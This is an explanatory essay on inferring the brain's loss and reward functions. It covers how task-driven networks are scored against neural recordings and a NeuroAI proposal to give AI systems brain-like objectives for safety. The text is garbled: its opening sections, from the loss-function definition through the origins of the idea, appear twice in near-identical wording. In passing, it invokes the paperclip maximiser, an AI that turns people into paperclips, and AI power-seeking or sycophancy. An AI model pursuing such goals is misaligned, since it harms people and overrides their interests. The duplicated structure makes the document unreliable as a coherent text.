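# Inferring the brain's loss functions and using them to make AI safer

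## What does it mean to say that the brain has a loss function?

A loss function is a formula that turns a learner's performance into a number, with lower numbers for better performance. Learning consists in bringing the number down. Engineers choose a loss function for almost every artificial neural network they train: a language model, for instance, has a high loss when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Some neuroscientists think that brains learn in a similar way, with loss functions that come from evolution instead of an engineer. (They often write "cost function" or "objective function" for the same thing.)

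If they are right, researchers could in principle find out what the brain's loss functions are, which some people who work on AI safety want to know. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes a plan to infer the loss and reward functions behind human learning and then give artificial systems similar objectives, instead of training them to copy what people do. How promising this looks depends a good deal on how much a loss function determines about a learner.

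### A loss function at work

Suppose that a learner sees three outcomes, 1, 2 and 9, and must settle on one number as its guess for all of them. The best guess depends on what counts as an error. If the loss is squared error, a guess g costs

(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + (9 − g)²

The slope of this curve is 6g − 24, which is zero at g = 4, the mean of the outcomes. The total there is 38, against 50 for a guess of 2. If the loss is absolute error, the guess costs

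|1 − g| + |2 − g| + |9 − g|

and the best guess is the median, 2, with a total of 8 against 10 for a guess of 4. Any small step up from 2 brings the guess closer to one outcome and takes it further from two, and the same goes for a small step down. Squaring makes large misses very expensive, so the 9 drags the guess upwards; under absolute error it has no such pull.

Neither formula specifies a learning rule, which is a procedure for finding the best guess. The learner could try a small change and keep it if the loss falls, or it could calculate the slope of the loss and step downhill. Both rules reach the same guess, though one may take far longer. The result also depends on which guesses the learner can produce. A device with a dial that stops at 3 will end up at 3 under squared error, however good its learning rule. In a neural network, the architecture (the units and how they connect)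 sets this limit.

Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, argued that neuroscientists should describe the brain in terms of an objective, a learning rule and an architecture. The designer of an artificial network specifies these three things, and training determines what each unit responds to. Mineault and colleagues remark that one might add the environment or the stimuli, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, counts training data as a fourth dimension. The guessing example suggests that this addition matters, since replacing the 9 with a 30 raises the best guess under squared error from 4 to 11 without changing the loss function, the learning rule or the architecture.

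A loss is harder to separate from a learning rule in a brain than on paper, because a learning rule can reduce a loss that no part of the learner calculates. For example, a learner that shifts its guess towards each outcome by a small fraction of the error will hover around the mean of the outcomes, while one that always shifts by the same tiny step will hover around the median. Both behave as though they were reducing a loss, but neither computes one. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, allow for the same possibility in the brain: the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken may reduce some error without a separate circuit that computes it. A search for a circuit that computes the loss could therefore fail even if the brain has a loss.

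If the outcomes had instead been 1, 2 and 3, the mean and median would both have been 2, and someone who saw only the final guess could not have told which loss produced it. Much of the difficulty in inferring the brain's loss functions comes from this same problem on a larger scale.

### Learning from reward

The learner in the example finds out how far it missed and in which direction. A thirsty rat in a maze gets much less information. It either finds water or doesn't, some time after it turned left. Reinforcement learning is the theory of how to learn from this kind of feedback.

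The rat's situation at a given moment (where it is, how thirsty it is) is its state. What it can do there, such as turning left, is an action, and its policy is the mapping from states to actions. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, say 10 for a drink and 0 for a stretch of bare corridor. The value of a state is the total reward that the rat can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

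value = expected total of (reward now) + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a drink worth 10 two steps ahead gives the rat's current position a value of 8.1. A corridor can therefore have a high value even though its reward is zero.

Value estimates improve through the reward prediction error, which is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If the rat moves one step closer to the drink, to a place with a value of 9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, so its estimate stays the same. If it instead finds a new wall and there is no other water, the new state's value is zero, the error is −8.1, and the rat should lower its estimate for the corridor.

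For a learner that acts, the negative of expected total reward can serve as the loss, since reducing it means increasing reward. In practice, a learner with squared error can calculate which changes would reduce its error. Reward depends on how the world responds, and the learner has no formula for that response, so, as Marblestone and colleagues point out, it can only vary its actions and observe the results.

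### Fitness, reward, local losses and values

"The brain's objective" is an ambiguous phrase, and a fair amount of confusion comes from sliding between its meanings.

One of them is evolutionary fitness. Evolution optimises for it in a loose sense, because natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants. But an animal cannot learn from its fitness. Adam Marblestone, first author on the 2016 paper, argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that a signal about survival or reproduction would come far too late to shape behaviour, since by then the animal would be dead or would have failed to mate.

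The genome can supply innate rewards, also called primary rewards, such as food and warmth. Marblestone adds play and exploration, which bring no immediate benefit but build skills that matter later. Innate rewards presumably tracked fitness well enough in the environments where they evolved, but the same rewards can fail to track it in a different environment. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but food never quite does, perhaps because the body can store fat for later. Mineault and colleagues mention that some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on food's persistent reward combined with the abundance of very palatable food.

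Other losses may train particular parts of the brain. An area involved in vision might learn by predicting its next input and reducing its prediction error, whether or not the animal found food. An area that controls movement might reduce the squared error of the movements. Marblestone and colleagues distinguish such local cost functions from value functions, which predict the whole animal's reward. They regard reward as important but don't think a single reward signal trains the brain from end to end.

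Finally, there is what a person ends up caring about, such as money, a friend's good opinion, or a professional reputation. Marblestone's example in Asterisk is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work one admires. The genome doesn't contain the concept of a scientist, so a value like this must be learned, presumably on top of some innate social reward. Mineault and colleagues call it an open question how learned rewards develop from primary ones. They think primary rewards strongly constrain the learned ones, which also depend heavily on the environment.

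A claim can be true of one of these and false of the others. For example, "the brain minimises surprise" might describe a patch of visual cortex quite well but a gambler very poorly. The distinction matters even more for AI safety. The plan is mostly to copy innate rewards, but people hope that an AI will care about others and refrain from harming them. Those traits belong with learned values, which people develop from innate rewards over a whole upbringing.

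### Where the idea came from

In 2016, deep learning researchers had recently found that training a network on a simple objective, such as labelling images correctly, could produce rich internal representations that nobody had designed. Neuroscientists had catalogued many cell types, brain areas and neural codes but had no comparable account of how they arose. Marblestone and colleagues proposed that optimisation could provide one. They hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between brain areas and change over development, and that the optimisation takes place within evolved structures specialised for jobs such as storing memories or routing information.

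The first hypothesis is stronger than the claim that behaviour is often close to optimal. Marblestone and colleagues claim that the brain has mechanisms for credit assignment, which means working out how much each of many connections contributed to a good or bad result. They also claim that it has mechanisms for specifying which cost function a given network has to reduce. Evolution would have tuned these specifying mechanisms to the needs of the species.

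They argue that a brain needs many cost functions because a general-purpose learner picks up whatever is statistically prominent in its input, which may not include what matters to the animal. Their best example is hands. A baby needs to learn about hands because they show what other people are doing, but in the raw visual input a hand is a small object of varying shape. Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a computer model that solves this problem with a crude innate detector for "movers", things that set other things in motion. Movers are often hands, so the detector supplies rough examples from which the system can learn what hands look like. Once it can recognise hands, the system can learn the direction of a person's gaze, using the rule of thumb that faces tend to look towards hands.

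Marblestone and colleagues argue that a learned detector can become better than the crude innate detector that teaches it, because the two use different cues. The innate detector responds only to motion, while the learned one comes to recognise a hand by its appearance or its position on the body, so the detectors can then correct one another. The model shows that this sort of bootstrapping can work, but psychologists were still investigating whether infants do it when the paper came out.

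The paper also argues that separating the optimisation procedure from the cost functions would let evolution make progress faster. If the cortex uses one general optimisation procedure, any improvement to it helps everywhere, while a change to one area's cost function can improve that area's work. I read this as a reason to look for the separation, since it is hardly evidence that the separation exists, and the paper describes the biological nature of the separation as an open question. It also mentions a rival account, in which every cortical area has the same cost function and only the inputs differ.

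## What does it mean to say that the brain has a loss function?

A loss function is a formula that turns a learner's performance into a number, with lower numbers for better performance. Learning consists in bringing the number down. Engineers choose a loss function for almost every artificial neural network they train: a language model, for instance, has a high loss when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Some neuroscientists think that brains learn in a similar way, with loss functions that come from evolution instead of an engineer. (They often write "cost function" or "objective function" for the same thing.)

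If they are right, researchers could in principle find out what the brain's loss functions are, which some people who work on AI safety want to know. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes a plan to infer the loss and reward functions behind human learning and give artificial systems similar objectives, instead of training them to copy what people do. How promising this looks depends a good deal on what a loss function determines about a learner.

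### A loss function at work

Suppose that a learner sees three outcomes, 1, 2 and 9, and must settle on one number as its guess for all of them. The best guess depends on what counts as an error. If the loss is squared error, a guess g costs

(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + (9 − g)²

The slope of this curve is 6g − 24, which is zero at g = 4, the mean of the outcomes. The total there is 38, against 50 for a guess of 2. If the loss is absolute error, the guess costs

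|1 − g| + |2 − g| + |9 − g|

and the best guess is the median, 2, with a total of 8 against 10 for a guess of 4. Any small step up from 2 brings the guess closer to one outcome and takes it further from two, and the same goes for a small step down. Squaring makes large misses very expensive, so the 9 drags the guess upwards; under absolute error it has no such pull.

Neither formula contains a learning rule, which is a procedure for finding the best guess. The learner could try a small change and keep it if the loss falls, or it could calculate the slope of the loss and step downhill. Both procedures arrive at the same guess, though one may take far longer. The result also depends on which guesses the learner can produce. A device with a dial that stops at 3 will end up at 3 under squared error, however good its learning rule. In a neural network, the possible guesses depend on the architecture,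 meaning the units and how they connect.

Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, argued that neuroscientists should pay more attention to the brain's objectives, learning rules and architecture. The designer of an artificial network specifies these three components, and training determines what each unit responds to. Mineault and colleagues remark that one might add the environment or the stimuli to the list, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, counts training data as a fourth component. The guessing example suggests that this addition matters, because replacing the 9 with a 30 raises the best guess under squared error from 4 to 11 without changing the loss function, the learning rule or the architecture.

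A loss is harder to separate from a learning rule in a brain than on paper, because a learner can reduce a loss without calculating it. For example, a learner that shifts its guess towards each outcome by a small fraction of the error will hover around the mean of the outcomes, while one that always shifts by the same tiny step, however large the error, will hover around the median. Both behave as though they were reducing a loss, though no part of either calculates one. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) allow in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the rules by which the brain's connections strengthen and weaken may likewise reduce some error without a separate circuit that computes it. A search for such a circuit could therefore fail even if the brain has a loss function.

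Different losses can also lead to the same guess. If the outcomes had been 1, 2 and 3, the mean and the median would both have been 2, and someone who saw only the final guess could not have told which loss produced it. This ambiguity, on a larger scale, causes much of the difficulty in inferring the brain's loss functions.

### Learning from reward

The learner in the example finds out how far it missed and in which direction. A thirsty rat in a maze gets much less information. It turns left, and some time later it either finds water or doesn't. Reinforcement learning is the theory of how to learn from this kind of feedback.

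The rat's situation at a given moment (where it is, how thirsty it is) is its state. What it can do there, such as turning left, is an action, and its policy is the mapping from states to actions. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, say 10 for a drink and 0 for a stretch of bare corridor. The value of a state is the total reward that the rat can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

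value = expected total of (reward now) + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a drink worth 10 that is two steps ahead gives the rat's current position a value of 8.1. So a corridor can have a high value even though its reward is zero.

Value estimates improve through the reward prediction error, which is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If the rat moves one step closer to the drink, to a place with a value of 9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, so the estimate stays the same. If the rat instead runs into a new wall, and the maze has no other water, the new state's value is zero. The error is then −8.1, and the rat's estimate for the corridor should fall.

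For a learner that acts, the reward function takes the place of a loss function, because maximizing expected total reward is the same as minimizing its negative. In practice, a learner with squared error can calculate which changes would reduce its error, but reward depends on how the world responds, and the learner has no formula for the world. As Marblestone and colleagues point out, it therefore has to vary what it does and see what happens.

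### Fitness, reward, local losses and values

"The brain's objective" is an ambiguous phrase, and a fair amount of confusion comes from sliding between its meanings.

People sometimes use "the brain's loss function" to mean evolutionary fitness. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, so in a loose sense evolution optimises for descendants. But an animal cannot learn from its fitness. Adam Marblestone, the 2016 paper's first author, explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that a signal about survival or reproduction would come too late to shape behaviour, because the animal would already be dead or have failed to mate.

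The genome can supply innate rewards, also called primary rewards, such as food and warmth. Marblestone adds play and exploration, which bring no immediate benefit but build skills that matter later. Innate rewards presumably tracked fitness well enough in the environments where they evolved, but they can fail to track it when the environment changes and the reward function stays the same. Obesity may be an example. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but food never quite does, perhaps because the body can store fat for later. Mineault and colleagues mention that some researchers blame this, together with the abundance of very palatable food, for the obesity epidemic.

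Other losses may train particular parts of the brain. A visual area might learn by reducing its error in predicting its next input, whether or not the animal finds food. An area that controls movement might reduce the squared error of the movements. Marblestone and colleagues distinguish these local cost functions from value functions, which predict the whole animal's future reward. They think reward is important but doubt that it alone trains the brain end to end.

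Finally, there are the things a person comes to care about, such as money, a friend's good opinion or a professional reputation. Marblestone's example in Asterisk is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work one admires. No genome contains the concept of a scientist, so people must learn a value like this from experience, presumably on top of some innate social reward. Mineault and colleagues call it an open question how learned rewards develop from primary ones. They think primary rewards strongly constrain learned ones, which also depend heavily on the environment.

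A claim can be true of one of these and false of the others. For example, "the brain minimises surprise" might describe a patch of visual cortex quite well but a gambler very poorly. The distinction matters even more for AI safety. The parts of the plan that deal with motivation would mostly copy innate rewards, but people hope for an AI that cares about others and refrains from harming them. Those are learned values, and humans need a whole upbringing to get from innate rewards to them.

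### Where the idea came from

By 2016, deep learning researchers had shown that training a network on a simple objective, such as labelling images correctly, could produce rich internal representations that nobody had designed. Neuroscientists had mostly concentrated on the details of neural codes, cells and circuits. Marblestone and colleagues tried to connect the two fields by hypothesising that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between brain areas and change over development, and that the optimisation takes place within specialised structures that evolved for jobs such as storing memories or routing information.

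The first hypothesis goes further than the observation that behaviour is often close to optimal. Marblestone and colleagues claim that the brain has mechanisms for credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection contributed to a good or bad result. They also claim that it has mechanisms for specifying which cost function each network has to reduce, and that evolution tuned these to the needs of the species.

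They argue that a brain would need many cost functions because a general-purpose learner picks up whatever is statistically prominent in its input, and what matters to an animal may not be prominent. Their best example is hands, which a baby needs to learn about because they show what other people are doing. In the raw visual input, though, a hand is a small object of varying shape. Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a computer model that gets around this with a crude innate detector for "movers", things that set other things in motion. Movers are often hands, so the detector supplies rough examples from which the system can learn what hands look like. Once it can recognise hands, the system can then learn to tell where a person is looking, using the rule of thumb that faces tend to look towards hands.

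Marblestone and colleagues argue that a learned detector can become better than the crude innate one that teaches it, because the two use different cues. The innate detector responds only to motion, while the learned one comes to recognise a hand by its appearance or its position on the body, and the detectors can then correct one another. The model shows that this sort of bootstrapping can work. When the paper came out, psychologists were still investigating whether infants learn this way.

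The paper also argues that evolution would make progress faster if the brain's optimisation procedure were separate from its cost functions. If the cortex uses one general procedure, any improvement to it helps every area, while a change to one area's cost function can improve that area's work. This is more a reason to look for the separation than evidence that it exists, and Marblestone and colleagues leave its biological nature open. They also mention a rival account, in which every cortical area has the same cost function and only the inputs differ.

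In the later Asterisk essay, Marblestone says more specifically that neuroscience could still help AI with training signals. He writes that researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules and have explored training signals least. He draws heavily on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and mostly innate parts that train them.

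### The argument for safety

Mineault and colleagues consider three ways to identify the brain's objectives. Researchers could train artificial networks on various tasks, see which come to resemble the brain, and use those networks' objectives in AI systems. They could infer the brain's reward functions, using the well-studied link between its reward circuits and reinforcement learning. Or they could catalogue evolutionarily ancient drives and build agents that have them.

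Objectives are attractive on this view because they are "implementation-free". An architecture or a learning rule may depend heavily on whether the machine is made of neurons or silicon chips, but squared error is the same formula in both. If human motivation comes down to reward functions, people could write these down, inspect them and choose which to install in a different machine. Mineault and colleagues would leave out whatever leads to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. Byrnes similarly proposes to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, "make some edits", and put them into an artificial general intelligence. Mineault and colleagues also cite the empirical claim that objectives carry over to new systems less brittly than copied behaviour does.

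They illustrate the hoped-for benefit with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only task is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An agent with prosocial rewards would have a motive to avoid causing mass suffering. An agent that explored with human-like caution would avoid drastic and irreversible changes, even if it had misunderstood its task. An agent with homeostatic drives, which, like thirst, weaken as they are satisfied, would find each additional paperclip less rewarding.

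These are reasonable guesses about isolated drives, but the thought experiment supports little more than that. An agent that has had enough of paperclips will do something else, and its other drives determine whether that is any better. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people have all three traits and still fight wars. They do not want to copy human motivation exactly, partly because of human failings and partly because an AI competing with people for the same niche could come into conflict with them.

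"Implementation-free" also needs some qualification. Squared error is fully implementation-free because it requires only a guess and an outcome. But a reward for friendly company requires something in the machine that can tell when company is friendly, and human brains learn at least part of that ability. Without that ability, "friendly company" in the formula refers to nothing, so an engineer who wanted to transplant the reward would also have to transplant or rebuild some of the surrounding architecture. Similarly, an engineer could delete aggression only if it were a separate term in the loss function, and it might instead result from several useful drives acting together in certain circumstances.

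### Does the brain minimise anything?

Inferring the brain's loss functions assumes that the brain has them. That assumption can be true in a trivial sense. Physicists can describe a thrown ball as following the path that minimises a certain quantity (strictly, makes it stationary), but this doesn't mean that the ball is learning. Marblestone and colleagues concede that one can construct a cost function for any dynamics after the fact by working backwards from the path the system took, but a function constructed this way explains nothing. Their more substantive claim is that the brain contains biological machinery that generates specific cost functions and delivers them to the networks that need training. They admit that knowledge of this machinery is limited.

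Even with such machinery, there may be no single quantity that the whole brain reduces. Suppose that learning takes a set of connection strengths from A to B to C and then back to A. No fixed loss can have fallen at every step, because it would have the same value at the end as at the start. Marblestone and colleagues suggest a test along these lines, which is to monitor many connections at once and check whether their changes mostly reduce some loss or mostly cycle. When they wrote, no one had developed the method, because it was hard to monitor so many connections.

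Circling can happen even when every part of a system is minimising something. Engineers sometimes train two networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to spot them. Each has its own loss, lowering one raises the other, and the pair may never settle. If the brain has, as Marblestone and colleagues put it, "not one cost function but a host of them", parts of it could circle in the same way.

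The best-known opposing view is the free energy principle, which holds that everything the brain does serves to reduce one quantity, roughly a measure of surprise. *Beyond the reducing valve* treats it as a powerful class of objective among many possible designs, but objects to making it the brain's only principle, because if one objective covers everything, it becomes hard to distinguish the effects of different objectives and architectures at the level of algorithms.

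The safety proposal requires only that some of the signals that train the brain, above all the social ones, are separate enough for researchers to identify and write down. The brain doesn't need to have a single master loss. Timing is a harder problem. Marblestone and colleagues think that the brain's cost functions change in sequence during development, involving simple visual contrasts early on and faces somewhat later, with each stage preparing for the next. If so, a list of the brain's objectives would be incomplete without the schedule.

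Researchers also cannot simply record from a brain region and solve for its loss, because some of its neurons may exist to produce error signals for the others, and neighbouring circuits may be learning different things. Marblestone and colleagues expect progress to require combining wiring maps, recordings, models and deliberate disturbances of the circuit. The simplest strategy they describe is to guess a loss, optimise an artificial network for it, and check whether the network's units come to respond like real neurons.

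## Can networks trained on a task show which objective the cortex is trained on?

Neuroscientists train "task-driven" artificial networks on a task the brain also performs, such as recognising objects, and then compare them with recordings from a brain area. If several networks differ only in their objectives, and one clearly matches the recordings best, the area probably either learns from a similar objective or was shaped by evolution as though it did.

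### From responses to a score

Suppose researchers want to know whether a patch of visual cortex learns by naming objects or by predicting what comes next in a scene. They build two networks with the same architecture and train one on each objective. Then they show the same few thousand images to both networks and to a monkey with electrodes in that patch of cortex, and record how each measured neuron and each network unit responds to each image.

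No unit corresponds to any particular neuron, so the researchers have to construct a correspondence. For each neuron, they use linear regression to find the weighted sum of units that best reproduces its responses to some of the images:

predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + … + wₙ × unit n

They keep these weights fixed and predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the fraction of the neuron's variation that the network explains.

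Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. Researchers measure this variability by repeating images, and they use the term "noise ceiling" for the best score a model could get despite it. If 60% of the variation in a neuron's responses depends on the image, and a network explains 30% of the total variation, the network has explained half of what any model could.

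The recordings influence only the weights in the formula. Researchers could instead fit an entire network to the recordings. Aran Nayebi, who builds models of the brain at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes this approach in *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* (2025), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, using the example of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) fitted directly to recordings from the retina. It might predict new responses very well without having any internal parts that correspond to the retina's cells. It also wouldn't help researchers identify the brain's objectives, because its only objective would have been to match the recordings.

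### Recognising objects

The method had its best-known success in the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that supports object recognition. V1, at the start of the series, responds mostly to edges. V4 is in the middle, and inferior temporal cortex (IT) is at the end. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed things like faces, chairs and boats on unrelated backgrounds, at many sizes, positions and angles.

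The researchers then ran thousands of small networks on the same images. About 2,000 had random settings, and another 2,000 came from an automated search for settings that sorted the images into categories well. In both groups, the networks that sorted better also predicted IT neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among the optimised ones, even though the search never used the neural recordings. Another search selected networks directly for how well they predicted IT, and the best of these predicted it no better than the best sorters did.

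For their main result, Yamins and colleagues built a larger network and chose its design by how well it recognised a separate collection of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variation at the median IT site, nearly double the figure for the best earlier models. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4. The V4 figure is perhaps more impressive, because the design was chosen for recognition at the top layer, yet the middle of the network also came to resemble the middle of the ventral stream. A hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4, so category information alone does not account for the network's fit.

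The small networks had connection weights drawn at random, and the search adjusted only 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range of the random weights. Only a simple classifier on top learned from examples, so the comparison doesn't show that IT learns by reducing its recognition errors. Yamins and colleagues credit "an evolutionary/developmental process" that selected for recognition, so evolution could have favoured good recognition while the cortex learned from a quite different objective. They also compared good recognisers with bad ones, which leaves open whether networks trained for another purpose would have done equally well.

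### Learning without labels

Engineers usually train recognition networks on a huge number of labelled images, and no infant gets that many labels. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, tried objectives that need no labels, and contrastive objectives did best. In contrastive training, a program makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it in different ways. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and the loss is low when copies of the same image get similar lists and different images get different ones.

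Contrastive networks predicted neurons in several ventral areas at least as well as the best networks trained with labels. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, a parallel study in humans, reports that in this comparison the contrastive networks matched label-trained ones in V1, V4 and IT, and did better than networks trained to reconstruct their input, predict the next video frame, judge depth or add colour to images. Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on video from head-mounted cameras worn by children, which weakened the match to the brain but preserved most of it.

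So the scores could separate some objectives, or at least these versions of them. The tie at the top between labelled recognition and contrastive learning is more of a problem, because they are very different theories of how a monkey learns to see. Contrastive learning needs only images, without a teacher to label them. The two may tie because both train a network to find features that stay the same when an object's position or size changes but still distinguish it from other things. If so, a high score is good evidence that the cortex has such features but weak evidence about how it got them.

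Behaviour may help to distinguish between objectives that otherwise match the brain equally well. When Zhuang and colleagues added a small number of labels to the contrastive training, the network's pattern of mistakes became substantially more like that of humans.

"Contrastive" also covers several formulas. A network could make two copies of an image similar by giving every image the same list of numbers, and the formulas prevent this in different ways. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* tests six formulas. One compares each image with other images, while another, Barlow Twins, penalises correlations between the network's outputs. Even if the cortex were found to learn contrastively, an engineer would still have to choose a formula.

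The tie matters for the idea that different brain areas have their own loss functions. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* provides evidence against the idea that the face-selective regions of human visual cortex learn from an objective about faces. A contrastive network trained on a wide range of unlabeled images developed units selective for particular categories, and its features predicted the face-selective regions better than the features of a network trained only on faces did. The face-only network had a narrower range of training images as well as a different objective, so the comparison doesn't rule out some other face-specific objective. But it does mean that researchers can't infer an area's objective from what its neurons respond to most strongly.

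### Seeing motion

The choice of objective seems to make more difference in the dorsal visual stream, a second series of areas whose neurons respond to motion. In *Your head is there to move you around*, Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) proposed that these neurons help an animal keep track of its own movement. They trained a network to infer the viewer's movement from video of a simulated environment. Its units accounted well for the selectivity of neurons in a large database of recordings from non-human primates. Networks trained to recognise actions in videos, with or without labels, could not explain the dorsal responses.

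A method that can identify objectives should produce a gap this wide, but the networks were also trained on different videos. A network trained on little footage from a camera moving through a scene might lack the right motion-sensitive units whatever its objective. The cleanest test would be to train networks with each objective on the same footage.

In *The Functional Specialization of Visual Cortex Emerges from Training Parallel Pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two parallel pathways on a single predictive loss. The network fitted mouse visual cortex better than other models did and could account for both the dorsal and the ventral areas. In a talk with the same title, co-author Blake Richards (2022) reported that self-supervised learning produced the specialisation if the network had some anatomical separation, while supervised learning did not.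 So both the objective and the architecture mattered. The two streams could specialise without having different losses. This fits the rival account, that every cortical area has the same cost function, better than it fits the hypothesis of many specialised ones.

Prediction has done well in other comparisons too. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a network trained to predict its immediate future input. It predicted V1 responses to films of natural scenes as well as or better than both networks trained on labelled images and models based on several older theories of visual coding. A later version, in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, captured neurons' response properties better than the alternatives it was tested against. But contrastive learning did better than other objectives, including next-frame prediction, in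 the macaque ventral stream. The studies used different networks, stimuli and animals, and any of these differences could have determined which objective did best.

It helps to keep the architecture fixed and vary only the task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares many tasks on macaque V1 and V4. For most tasks, V4 matched a higher layer of the network than V1 did, as expected from anatomy. But both areas matched the same layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, as they did in an untrained network with the same architecture. The ordering of areas therefore can't come from the architecture alone. This comparison uses more information than a single score per area, and it supports the rough conclusion that semantic tasks, which concern what things are, describe V4 better than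 tasks about simple image structure.

### Why scores tie

Language provides the clearest case of two objectives that fit brain data equally well even though one of them can't be the brain's objective. Antonello and Huth (2024), whose work Mineault and colleagues discuss, compared a network trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. The two networks predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well, but the listeners spoke only English, so their brains can't have been trained to translate German. Both networks must have learned features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain has similar features. Antonello and Huth concluded that next-word prediction is "simply one way out of many to discover useful linguistic features".

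The regression makes ties more likely. Suppose a neuron's response is 3a + b, where a is the amount of vertical contour in an image and b is its brightness. One network has a unit for a and a unit for b, so weights of 3 and 1 predict the neuron perfectly. Another network has no such units. It has one for a + b and one for a − b. But weights of 2 and 1 give

2(a + b) + 1(a − b) = 3a + b

and the prediction is again perfect. With enough clean data, linear regression can't distinguish two networks if each one's units are weighted sums of the other's. A stricter mapping could. If each neuron had to match a single unit, up to scale, neither network would match this neuron, but they would do differently on a neuron that responded to brightness alone. The price is that a strict mapping may reject a good model because its units happen to mix features differently from the cortex.

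Conwell and colleagues (2024) used billions of regressions to match vision networks to brain data, but still found it difficult to make fine distinctions between loss functions, according to Mineault and colleagues. Scores for how well networks match the brain have been more useful for coarse comparisons. For example, deep networks match the brain better than classical computer vision models do, and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes) match it better than ordinary networks do.

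### A benchmark that stopped moving

Brain-Score is a benchmark that compares many networks with many sets of brain recordings. One hope behind it was that better scores would point towards better objectives, so researchers could improve their models by keeping each change that raised the score. Mineault and colleagues plotted its visual scores on nine datasets and found that they had been roughly flat for six years, while engineers made rapid progress on many other benchmarks.

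Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks that were better at recognition also matched IT better. Networks have since become far better at recognition, but Linsley and colleagues (2023) observed that image classifiers had become less like the brain as they became more accurate, and Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that scaling up improved the match to neurons only modestly. Recognition performance may predict similarity to the brain well only among weak networks. A primate's visual system isn't optimized for accuracy on an image-labelling benchmark, and at some point a network can gain accuracy by using cues that a primate ignores.

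Mineault and colleagues suggest that the networks may also be too similar to each other. Most networks submitted to a benchmark come from engineering, where people copy what works, so their representations may differ in only a few ways. If none of those differences brings a network closer to the brain, ranking the networks will not show how to make them more brain-like.

Scores are also noisy, and small changes to the evaluation procedure can change which network ranks first. In many of the regressions used to predict brain responses from a network's activity, the weights far outnumber the images used to fit them, so many different sets of weights fit the responses perfectly. How well the chosen set predicts new responses depends partly on how many dimensions the network's activity has. A network whose activity has a convenient number of dimensions could therefore score higher even if its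 objective was wrong. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the scores can't currently identify the brain's objective functions, so someone could submit the right network and fail to recognise it.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested that possibility by replacing the brain with artificial networks of known architecture and checking whether standard comparison methods could identify the right architecture. The methods had mixed success, which depended partly on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of images. They tested only architectures, but there is no obvious reason to expect objectives to be easier to identify.

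A network can also resemble the brain because of design choices that aren't part of the theory being tested. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Some networks trained to keep track of location develop similar units. Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) trained networks under many different settings and argued that these units owed more to particular implementation choices than to the objective. If researchers adjust such choices until grid-like units appear, they have partly built in the result, which makes it weaker evidence that the objective explains grid cells.

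### Choosing better tests

These results are stronger evidence against ranking ready-made networks on old datasets than against using task-driven networks at all. Mineault and colleagues point out that researchers collected many of the standard datasets over a decade ago for other purposes. In the guessing example from the first section, the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 could not distinguish squared from absolute error, but 1, 2 and 9 could. Experimenters can similarly choose stimuli for which two networks predict different responses, often called controversial stimuli. Two networks might predict almost identical responses to ordinary photographs but very different responses to a synthetic image, and a neuron's response to that image would be evidence against at least one of the networks.

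In closed-loop experiments, researchers use a network to design an image that should drive a neuron strongly, show it to the animal, record the response, and use the result to choose the next image. This is a harder test than predicting responses to photographs, because the network's predictions have to hold for images that were not chosen to make the comparison easy. Several groups have used task-driven networks to control neural activity this way.

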